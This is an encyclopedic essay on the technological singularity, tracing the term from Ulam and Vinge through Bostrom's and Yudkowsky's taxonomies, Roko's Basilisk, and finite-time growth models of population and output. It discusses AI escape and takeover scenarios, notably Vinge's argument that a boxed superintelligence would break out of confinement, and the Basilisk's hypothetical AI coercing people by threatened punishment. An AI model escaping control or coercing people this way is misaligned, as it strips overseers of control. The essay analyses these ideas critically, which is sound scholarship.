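# The technological singularity as a limit on prediction, and its role in Roko's Basilisk

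## Where the idea of a singularity came from, and what Roko's Basilisk is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes irreversible and people can no longer predict its course. Writers disagree about which of those features define it, and the word's meaning has changed since a mathematician first applied it to human history in print in 1958. Roko's Basilisk is the argument that, after such a point, a superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not done enough to bring it about. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

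### From a memoir to a NASA symposium

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and worked on the early theory of computing, died in 1957. The next year, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a memoir of him, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). In a single sentence, Ulam described a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. He wrote that these made history appear to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

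Ulam wrote only that one sentence about the talk. He gave no date, did not say who chose the term, and did not mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" comes from complex analysis, where it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The metaphor suits von Neumann, who liked to forecast. Elsewhere in the memoir, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of predicting the future from history to "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A singularity is a point that such an extension cannot reach. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's forecasts for the years before and during the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but von Neumann also expected another calamity almost immediately after the war, and it did not come.

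In a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He also credits I. J. Good, a statistician working in England, with an early version in 1959 of the idea that made him famous in this field. Good published the full version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

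Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. No one did, but the mechanism he described does not depend on the date.

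Vernor Vinge connected Good's mechanism to the word "singularity". Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, some of it about this idea. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, centres on an AI Power that wakes after five billion years and starts destroying civilizations by the million. He seems to have arrived at the word independently of Ulam. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and looked for precursors when he wrote his essay of the early 1990s.

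Vinge first put the idea in print in a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists the piece as the earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense, and Vinge called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

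Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained the choice of the word "singularity" with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, which need not involve anything becoming infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The image of the black hole can mislead because physicists and mathematicians often associate singularities with infinite quantities, which Vinge did not insist on.

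For some years the idea circulated mostly among science-fiction writers and their readers, not all of whom took it seriously. In spring 1994, a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers told people that microelectronics and genetic engineering were already obsolete.

Most later writers cite Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he prepared for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might do the same; a person and a computer might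 become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He thought that using computers to amplify human minds was probably easier than building a mind from nothing.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He based them mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but acknowledged that he could be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed. The machines of 1992 might then fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would remember the period as a golden age that was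 also an end of progress.

Vinge took from Good's paper the idea of a runaway, in which minds better than ours speed up progress, including progress in making still better minds. He thought Good hadn't taken the idea far enough. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge also quoted Ulam's sentence, but wrote that von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress", whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. Vinge was guessing at von Neumann's meaning from a single secondhand sentence, but his reading fits that sentence, which mentions technology and ways of life and no new kind of mind. In the 2001 interview, Vinge allowed that the two ideas overlap,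 since both end in a situation that people cannot know in advance. The causes differ, however, because technology could in principle accelerate past anyone's understanding while humans remained the only agents in the world. Vinge's version includes a superhuman agent, which Roko's Basilisk requires.

### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singleton

Later writers replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" with "superintelligence", a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives an early definition, under which a superintelligence must greatly outdo the most capable people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. Bostrom's definition excludes a chess program, however well it plays. It also excludes large companies and the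 scientific community as a whole, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects and are much worse than one person at many tasks. Bostrom's example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition leaves open whether the superintelligence runs on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each round makes the next one faster or larger. It might produce superintelligence, but either could happen without the other. Engineers might reach superintelligence slowly, through decades of ordinary human research, or a feedback process might begin and then run out of easy improvements well short of superintelligence.

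Roko's post relies on the term "singleton", the least familiar of the three. Mathematicians use it for a set with one member. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A singleton need not micromanage, and such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life. When one state goes bad, its people can sometimes leave or its neighbours can step in, but Bostrom warned that a bad singleton would remove those protections.

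In the usual account, an intelligence explosion carries one AI so far ahead of everyone else that it becomes a singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton* reference page lists this as one way a singleton could form, alongside a world government armed with mind control and surveillance. The AI route is possible, but each step needs its own argument. Several superintelligences might arrive at about the same time and hold one another in check, which would leave no singleton.

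### From Vinge to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, carried these ideas from science fiction to LessWrong. Yudkowsky (1998) began *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to an internet mailing list, by quoting Vinge's recollection that he had wanted interstellar empires but found that his own optimism about technology ruled them out. Yudkowsky admired this, writing that a good philosophy contradicts you and does not bend to your wishes.

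Yudkowsky later co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that was publishing as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by 2013. The old name made it easy to mistakenly associate him with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the singularity. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

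The Singularity Institute's staff held a view closer to Good's than to forecasts based largely on hardware trends, such as Vinge's. In a statement of its position, the institute said that it did not know when the intelligence explosion would happen and wanted to work out how to make its consequences good. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that faster chips alone would not solve. The staff expected the danger to come from an AI's indifference rather than from a robot rebellion like those in films, because human survival takes scarce resources that an AI might use for something else.

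As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligence the right goal from the start. He called that goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He also worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he feared that an AI built without a good decision theory would behave erratically. Both subjects came up constantly on LessWrong, which he had founded, so by 2010 regular readers were used to asking what an ideally designed superintelligence would do and why.

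On 15 July of that year, Vinge told a conference on applied AI that he still stood by his window of 2005 to 2030, according to the notes for the talk (Vinge, 2010). Roko published his post the same month. In it he supposes that the singularity goes well and that the resulting singleton is a superintelligent AI that pursues humanity's extrapolated wishes. Such an AI would want to have come into existence as early and as surely as possible, since people die during any delay and a failure might mean losing everything. It could not influence the past directly, but people alive now can think about what it will be like. If they expect it to punish those who knew of the risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their spare money to reducing them, that expectation might move them to give. So the AI might hold to a policy of punishing them, and the people most exposed would be those who had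 followed the argument, because only they could have responded to the threat. The idea is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile whose glance kills, because the supposed harm comes from learning of it. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and did not intend the post to recruit people to help it.

Most readers of the forum rejected the argument. According to LessWrong's account, the most common objection was that an existing AI gains nothing by punishing people for past actions and would see the punishment as a waste of resources. The forum's members have an interest in saying they rejected the argument, since outsiders have often cited the Basilisk as proof that they are credulous. But according to the same account, writers who say the members believed in the Basilisk have cited little evidence beyond the moderators' behaviour. Yudkowsky had deleted the post and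 banned the topic for several years, which made the idea far better known and the original discussion harder to consult.

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves, Vinge said the event is called a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The best case that Roko started from placed an AI beyond that point, yet he described its goals, its reasoning about people long dead or long since changed, and the particular group it would single out. If Vinge was right about how little anyone can know of such a mind, it is unclear how Roko, or a frightened reader of his post, could know what it would do to them.

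## What the word "singularity" claims: speed, superintelligence, unpredictability, irreversibility

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week mailing list discussion open to anyone followed. Nick Bostrom's comment did the most to clarify the debate. He pointed out that "singularity" had at least three separate meanings, that one writer might switch between them, and that each needed its own name.

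The speed claim, called verticality, is that technological development will become so fast that a graph of progress against time turns almost straight up. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create a mind far beyond the human one. Unpredictability is the claim that people living before the singularity cannot know what comes after it. Bostrom stressed how strong this last claim is. It means that nobody living before the singularity could know more about what follows, which goes further than admitting that one knows little about it.

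Bostrom then considered the case where Verticality and Superintelligence turn out true but Unpredictability turns out false. He asked whether we should say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but wanted it settled so that people would stop misunderstanding one another. He regretted that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition, because he doubted that the singularity would be unpredictable. Under that definition, one successful forecast about life under a superintelligence would show that no singularity had happened, however drastically the world had changed.

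In his reply, Vinge reduced his notion to two points. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This combines Bostrom's superintelligence claim with a weakened unpredictability claim. Vinge demoted the speed claim to a "plausible side effect" and supported it by analogy. Natural selection tests changes in living animals, at the pace of the real world. People can test ideas in their heads much faster, and machines could run such tests faster than brains can. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he saw problems with that claim if progress is measured as economists measure it, by growth in world output.

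Vinge's two points answer Bostrom's question. A superintelligence that people could partly predict would still make a singularity, provided that its world was harder to understand than anything before it. Vinge admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version, in which superhumans are unknowable, but he had no decisive argument for it and increasingly found the milder view plausible. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but complained, in a message that Lorrey (1998) quotes in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since Vinge had also said something about the kind of change. But Vinge gave no threshold for "less understandable", so it is hard to say what could prove his claim wrong.

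### Sandberg's versions and Yudkowsky's schools

Anders Sandberg, another of the symposium's commentators and later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already divided the word's meanings differently. In his Transcension, people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable, for instance by copying their minds into computers. His Inflexion Point is the moment on an S-shaped curve when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. His Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Sandberg thought Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because it tends to end discussion, as people conclude that nobody can predict anything and stop thinking. Vinge replied that the Prediction Horizon was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey.

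Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools and gave each a core claim, which is modest, and a strong claim, which is not.

The accelerating-change school holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people expect roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

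The event-horizon school reasons that human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far, so the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version of this claim is that a person must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as only someone who played chess as well as IBM's computer Deep Blue could know where it would move. On that view, the future after such a mind appears is absolutely unpredictable.

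The intelligence-explosion school builds on Good's idea that smarter minds can design still smarter ones. Yudkowsky compared its strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process surges and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. The growth need not be smoothly exponential.

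Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event-horizon school because it is a prediction about what happens after that point. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, which expects the trend to steepen once faster minds do the research. These two schools conflict with each other too, though less obviously. Forecasting an explosion means forecasting that smarter-than-human minds will try to make even smarter ones and succeed, which nobody could do if their behavior were absolutely unpredictable.

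The three classifications line up only roughly:

| Bostrom's claim | Nearest version (Sandberg, 1998) | Nearest school (Yudkowsky, 2007) | Nearest writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verticality (speed) | Inflexion Point, which adds a later slowdown | Accelerating change | Kurzweil |
| Superintelligence | Transcension, in part | Intelligence explosion | Good |
| Unpredictability | Prediction Horizon | Event horizon | Vinge |

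The middle row fits worst. Bostrom's superintelligence claim is about what will exist, and an intelligence explosion is one way superintelligence could come about. Transcension overlaps with that claim only where the transformed people become superhumanly intelligent, and it adds the claim that they would be unknowable.

The Inflexion Point is also an odd member of the list, since it identifies the singularity with the end of acceleration. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity in their FAQ as the time when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky refused to count this as a school, objecting that it was only a definition and that nothing followed from it. The definition does imply that anyone who extrapolates the earlier acceleration past that date will overestimate technological progress, but it gives no reason to think the date is near or that life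 will be strange when it comes.

Kurzweil belongs mainly in the top row. He argues mainly from a "law of accelerating returns", which Sandberg (2009) sets out in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the exponential growth rate itself rises. Any one approach, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and then a new one takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to both. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as holding that this trend makes the singularity inevitable and near.

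In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His definition does not mention superintelligence, though he expects it. *Technological singularity*, an encyclopedia article archived in 2014, groups him with Vinge among those who define the event by the creation of superintelligence and who think its aftermath is difficult or impossible to predict. He could therefore go in any of the three rows, depending on the passage. The top row is still the best place for him, because his other claims follow from the one about speed.

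Good is easier to classify, since he argued that an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence. His proviso that the machine be docile shows that he thought people could predict something about such a mind.

Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the event-horizon school, but Vinge's argument also depends on the middle row. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of his NASA essay, Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is better in some way that speed alone does not provide. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

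When Sandberg returned to the subject in 2009, he counted nine meanings and found several of them even within Vinge's essay. He considered the main ones to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, a grouping he credited to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The others include a "phase transition" to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. He also noted that people who agree on the mechanism still mean different things, since the change might happen to one small group or the whole economy, and might take as long as a computation or a historical era.

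Some writers now keep only one of these meanings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the idea of an intelligence explosion but explicitly decline to defend other claims popularly associated with "singularity", such as that computer chips will keep improving on trend or that technology must grow exponentially. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier paper, the philosopher David Chalmers defines the term as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition does not depend on what people can predict.

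### What "irreversible" could mean

None of Bostrom's claims, Yudkowsky's schools or Sandberg's nine meanings is about irreversibility. Sandberg's phase transition comes closest, but many phase transitions are reversible, such as water freezing into ice. Popular definitions, including Kurzweil's, add that the change is irreversible. "Irreversible" could mean three things, and only one of them distinguishes a singularity from the ordinary history of technology.

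Irreversibility might mean that people cannot unlearn what they have found out. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In 1938 nobody knew how to begin building them, and a government cannot restore that ignorance by disarming. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990, but the physics remained in the world's libraries.

Writing is a less secure example of irreversibility than it looks. The Mycenaean Greeks kept palace accounts in a script now called Linear B. Only a few clerks had ever needed it, so the script disappeared when the palaces fell around 1200 BC, and Greeks seem to have written nothing for about four centuries. Nobody expects the world to forget writing now, but that is because billions of people can read and every institution depends on documents.

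That reason is an example of dependence, where a technology is irreversible because giving it up would do too much harm. A country could abolish writing, but it would lose its law, its medicine and most of its trade. Dependence on nuclear weapons is weaker and of another kind. People don't need them for food, but a state that relies on them for protection may not dare to disarm while its rivals keep theirs.

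The remaining sense is loss of power, in which nobody who wants to undo the change is able to. A superintelligence in control of the world would meet this condition. Writing does not, and neither do nuclear weapons, since the governments that own the warheads could dismantle them if they agreed to. Loss of power does not require either of the other conditions. A superintelligence could still rule people who had forgotten how it was built, and people who were able to live without it might still have no way to remove it.

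If "irreversible" means only permanent knowledge or dependence, it also describes nuclear weapons and writing, and adds nothing to a definition of the singularity. It does add something if it means that people lose power. But a superintelligence need not cause that loss, because Good's docile machine would let people switch it off. A singleton need not cause it either, since a world republic would count as one and could vote to change course. Whether the change can be reversed depends on who holds power and what they want. An AI in control could presumably restore the old world if it chose, so the change would be irreversible for people but not for the AI.

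Vinge argued in 1993 that people would lose this power. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's time. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed and argued that people could confine superintelligent machines and use their results safely. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines without rules.

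The prison example is suggestive, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the house has a weak point he can find by thought alone. The argument about rules assumes that safety rules greatly reduce an AI's ability and that nobody can stop rivals from ignoring them. Neither argument is needed if people hand control to an AI because they find it useful, since they could then lose power by depending on it, without the AI ever escaping.

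An irreversible event is not necessarily inevitable, since people might be able to prevent something they could never undo. Vinge believed the singularity would be both. He wrote that if it can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He added that even the largest avalanche starts from something small, and that people are free to choose the starting conditions.

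Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* draws a similar lesson from the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. An imperceptible push decides which of two valleys the rock rolls into. Transpolitica concludes that people must act before the coming singularity passes beyond human influence. The rock's fall is both irreversible and unpredictable. Nobody can forecast its path because the causes are too small to measure, whereas Vinge's unpredictability comes from an intelligence greater than our own. A superintelligence might be hard to predict for either reason, and the remedies would differ.

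### Three hard cases

Sandberg's 2009 survey includes a simple model in which superintelligence arrives gradually. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y = a + bt, where a is its present level, b its yearly gain and t the number of years. On an invented scale where people stand at 100, machines that start at 40 and gain 1.2 a year reach human level after fifty years, without their progress ever speeding up. Sandberg calls this a "linear singularity". He adds that it might still surprise people, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

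The superintelligence claim is true in this case, and the speed claim may be false. The mild unpredictability claim could still be true, since slow change can also lead to a strange world. People could lose power, but probably only by becoming dependent, giving up one decision after another over decades in which they could have stopped.

Vinge would probably call a fifty-year transition to a world remade by superhuman AI a singularity. In his 2005 talk, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", perhaps complete in under 100 hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. He counted both as passages through the singularity, put Kurzweil's book under the soft kind, and hoped for a soft takeoff because it would leave time for thought. Fifty years is a loose fit, though, for a takeoff he described as lasting years. Chalmers requires a rapid rise, so the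 case probably fails his definition. Hanson thought the timing made Vinge's view radical. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AIs may appear and remake the world within a billion years, while Vinge expected them to do it within a few years of arriving. A fifty-year transition is much closer to Vinge's few years than to a billion.

If factories doubled their output every month while people still did all the designing, growth would be explosive without superintelligence, so the speed claim would be true and the superintelligence claim false. The change might be too fast for anyone to follow, as Ulam's sentence about von Neumann suggests. It would leave permanent knowledge and soon create a great deal of dependence, but humans would still hold all the power, even if a few of them held nearly all of it.

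Bostrom denied that this would be a singularity. He thought that even with advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, the work of designing complex machines would limit progress to a pace that was very fast by ordinary standards. Vinge agreed, and expected that tools and design problems would grow so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Chalmers's definition also excludes this case. Chalmers (2016) separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines build ever faster machines, and points out that either could in principle happen without the other. Kurzweil's sentence about fast and deep change would include the factories if their effects on human life were irreversible. The looser usage reported in the encyclopedia article would also include them, because it counts any radical change from a technology such as nanotechnology.

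The last case is a superintelligence whose goals people know. Its builders have set and checked its goals, it has improved itself rapidly, and it now runs the world. The speed and superintelligence claims are true, but the strong unpredictability claim is false, because anyone who knows the machine's goals knows something about what comes after. The case fits Chalmers's definition and is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. It also fits Vinge's milder claim, since a person can know that a chess computer plays to win and still not know its next move. On the strongest event-horizon view, the case either cannot arise or is not a singularity. Whether people could reverse the change would depend on the machine's goals, because a machine whose goals included leaving people the final say would give them the power to dismiss it.

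This is close to the case that Roko described, in which the AI's goal is to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes.

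## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

Equations that reach infinity at a finite date fit the long history of human population and output surprisingly well, and one of them does so on 13 November 2026. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, believed progress could actually become infinite on a finite date.

The kind of mathematical singularity that matters here is a point near which a function's value grows without limit. A simple example is 50/(50 − t), which equals 1 when t is 0, passes 1,000 shortly before t reaches 50, and has no value at 50, where the denominator is zero. If t counts years, a quantity that follows this function has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it passes every number before the fiftieth year ends.

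### Why exponential growth never gets there

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = k·x, where x is the quantity, t is time and k is a fixed growth rate. Its solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting value, so x is finite at every t. At 2% a year, every doubling takes about 35 years.

The result changes if the growth rate rises as x rises:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a), with a above zero

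The growth rate is now k·x^a, so a bigger x grows faster in percentage terms as well as in absolute ones. Dividing both sides by x^(1+a) and integrating gives

1/x^a = 1/x0^a − a·k·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t* = 1/(a·k·x0^a). When 1/x^a reaches zero, x is infinite.

With a = 1, k = 0.02 a year and x0 = 1, t* is 50 years and x is again 50/(50 − t). At the start x grows at 2% a year, like the exponential. It doubles in 25 years, by which time it is growing at 4% a year, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that 6.25, and so on. These infinitely many doubling times add up to 50 years. After ten doublings x is 1,024 and about 18 days remain. The exponential grows less than threefold over the same 50 years.

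A singularity occurs for any a above zero, but not when a is exactly zero. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls such conditions a "knife edge" and objects that forecasts of explosive growth depend on which side the economy falls on. The objection is sound when the question is whether growth ever reaches infinity, but weaker when it is what happens within a lifetime. With a = 0.01 in the example above, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and for the first century nobody could tell the curve from an exponential.

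### The doomsday of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to world population in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people differ because they can communicate and so form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then have better living conditions and grow faster.

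They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and found the best fit by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an a of about 1.01, very close to the worked case. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The date 2026.87 falls on Friday, 13 November, which gave the paper its title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke, and later economists who used its method took it as one. The paper also said that people would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

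The curve matched actual population closely for three decades. The populations below come from the table in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the other columns are calculated from that table and the formula.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over the next decade (% a year) | Actual growth over the next decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
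| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | | |

Population was still running ahead of the doomsday curve in 1987, when the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it fell behind around 1993. The difference between the two accounts is small, since the real population and the curve crossed at about that time.

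The growth columns show that the equation had failed well before then. It requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year. The total stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s, so the failure was not visible from the total alone.

The formula gives about 700 billion people in mid-August 2026, three months before the date, and has no value on the date itself. The actual population in mid-August was about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

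Population stopped following the fitted curve because families had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown so fast because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more. Once more children survived, parents chose smaller families, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that holding population steady would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and most of the world reached that point without the "peoplo-stat" they imagined for controlling it. Population is still growing because death rates fell too.

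### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered only a loose idea about coalitions to explain their curve. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve technology faster. For most of history, better technology increased population rather than income per person, because population grew until food ran short. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, then the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is the equation above with a = 1.

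Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million B.C. to 1990. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. The slope was nearly the same when he used only the data after 200 B.C., so it did not depend on the guesses about prehistory, but it roughly doubled when he used eleven evenly spaced dates. If population had kept growing from its 1990 level according to the 37-period slope, it would have become infinite in about 2026, close to the date given by von Foerster's formula.

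Kremer's fuller model predicts that the acceleration ends, so he did not make that forecast. Population growth has a maximum rate, so technology eventually grows faster than population and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because education matters more and the time spent raising a child costs more in lost wages. Kremer could see the slowdown in his data by 1993, so this wasn't a blind prediction. But the model shows that one can accept the mechanism behind a finite-time singularity and still explain why the singularity never comes.

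### Fits to world output

Population has been a poor measure of what humanity can do since people began turning extra output into higher incomes instead of more children. World output may be a better measure, but nobody recorded it before modern times, so economists estimate early output by multiplying rough population figures by a subsistence income. So for most of the period, a fit to output is largely another fit to population.

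In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson used such a series reaching back two million years and argued that it fits three periods of ordinary exponential growth, each about a hundred times faster than the last. In his preferred fit, from the May 2000 version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which took over around 4900 B.C. Industry takes over only around 2020, after a long, gradual transition, and doubles output every 6.3 years once it is fully in place.

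For comparison, Hanson also fitted a single accelerating curve like von Foerster's. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three-mode model. The three-mode model has more adjustable parameters, which makes a closer fit easier, but a gap that large is hard to explain by that alone.

Output in Hanson's model stays finite at every date, because the model has only a few growth modes and each is exponential. He calculated that if another transition resembled the earlier ones, output might then double about every two weeks, and that this change might come within the next century. That estimate extrapolates from two or three transitions, one of them the spread of early humans. Growth in the present mode has also differed from what his fit suggests, since the most recent doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

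*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) returns to the single accelerating curve and adds chance to it. Its series for world output starts in 10,000 B.C., with four million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. In the model, random shocks such as plagues and wars change output and affect its later path. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output merely possible.

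Those figures assume that the equation is right, and Roodman's checks suggest that it isn't quite right. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Growth in the nineteenth century was near the top of the forecast range three times in a row, and growth since 1990 has stayed below the predicted rate. A correct model's errors would be random. The curve without the shocks also passes $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

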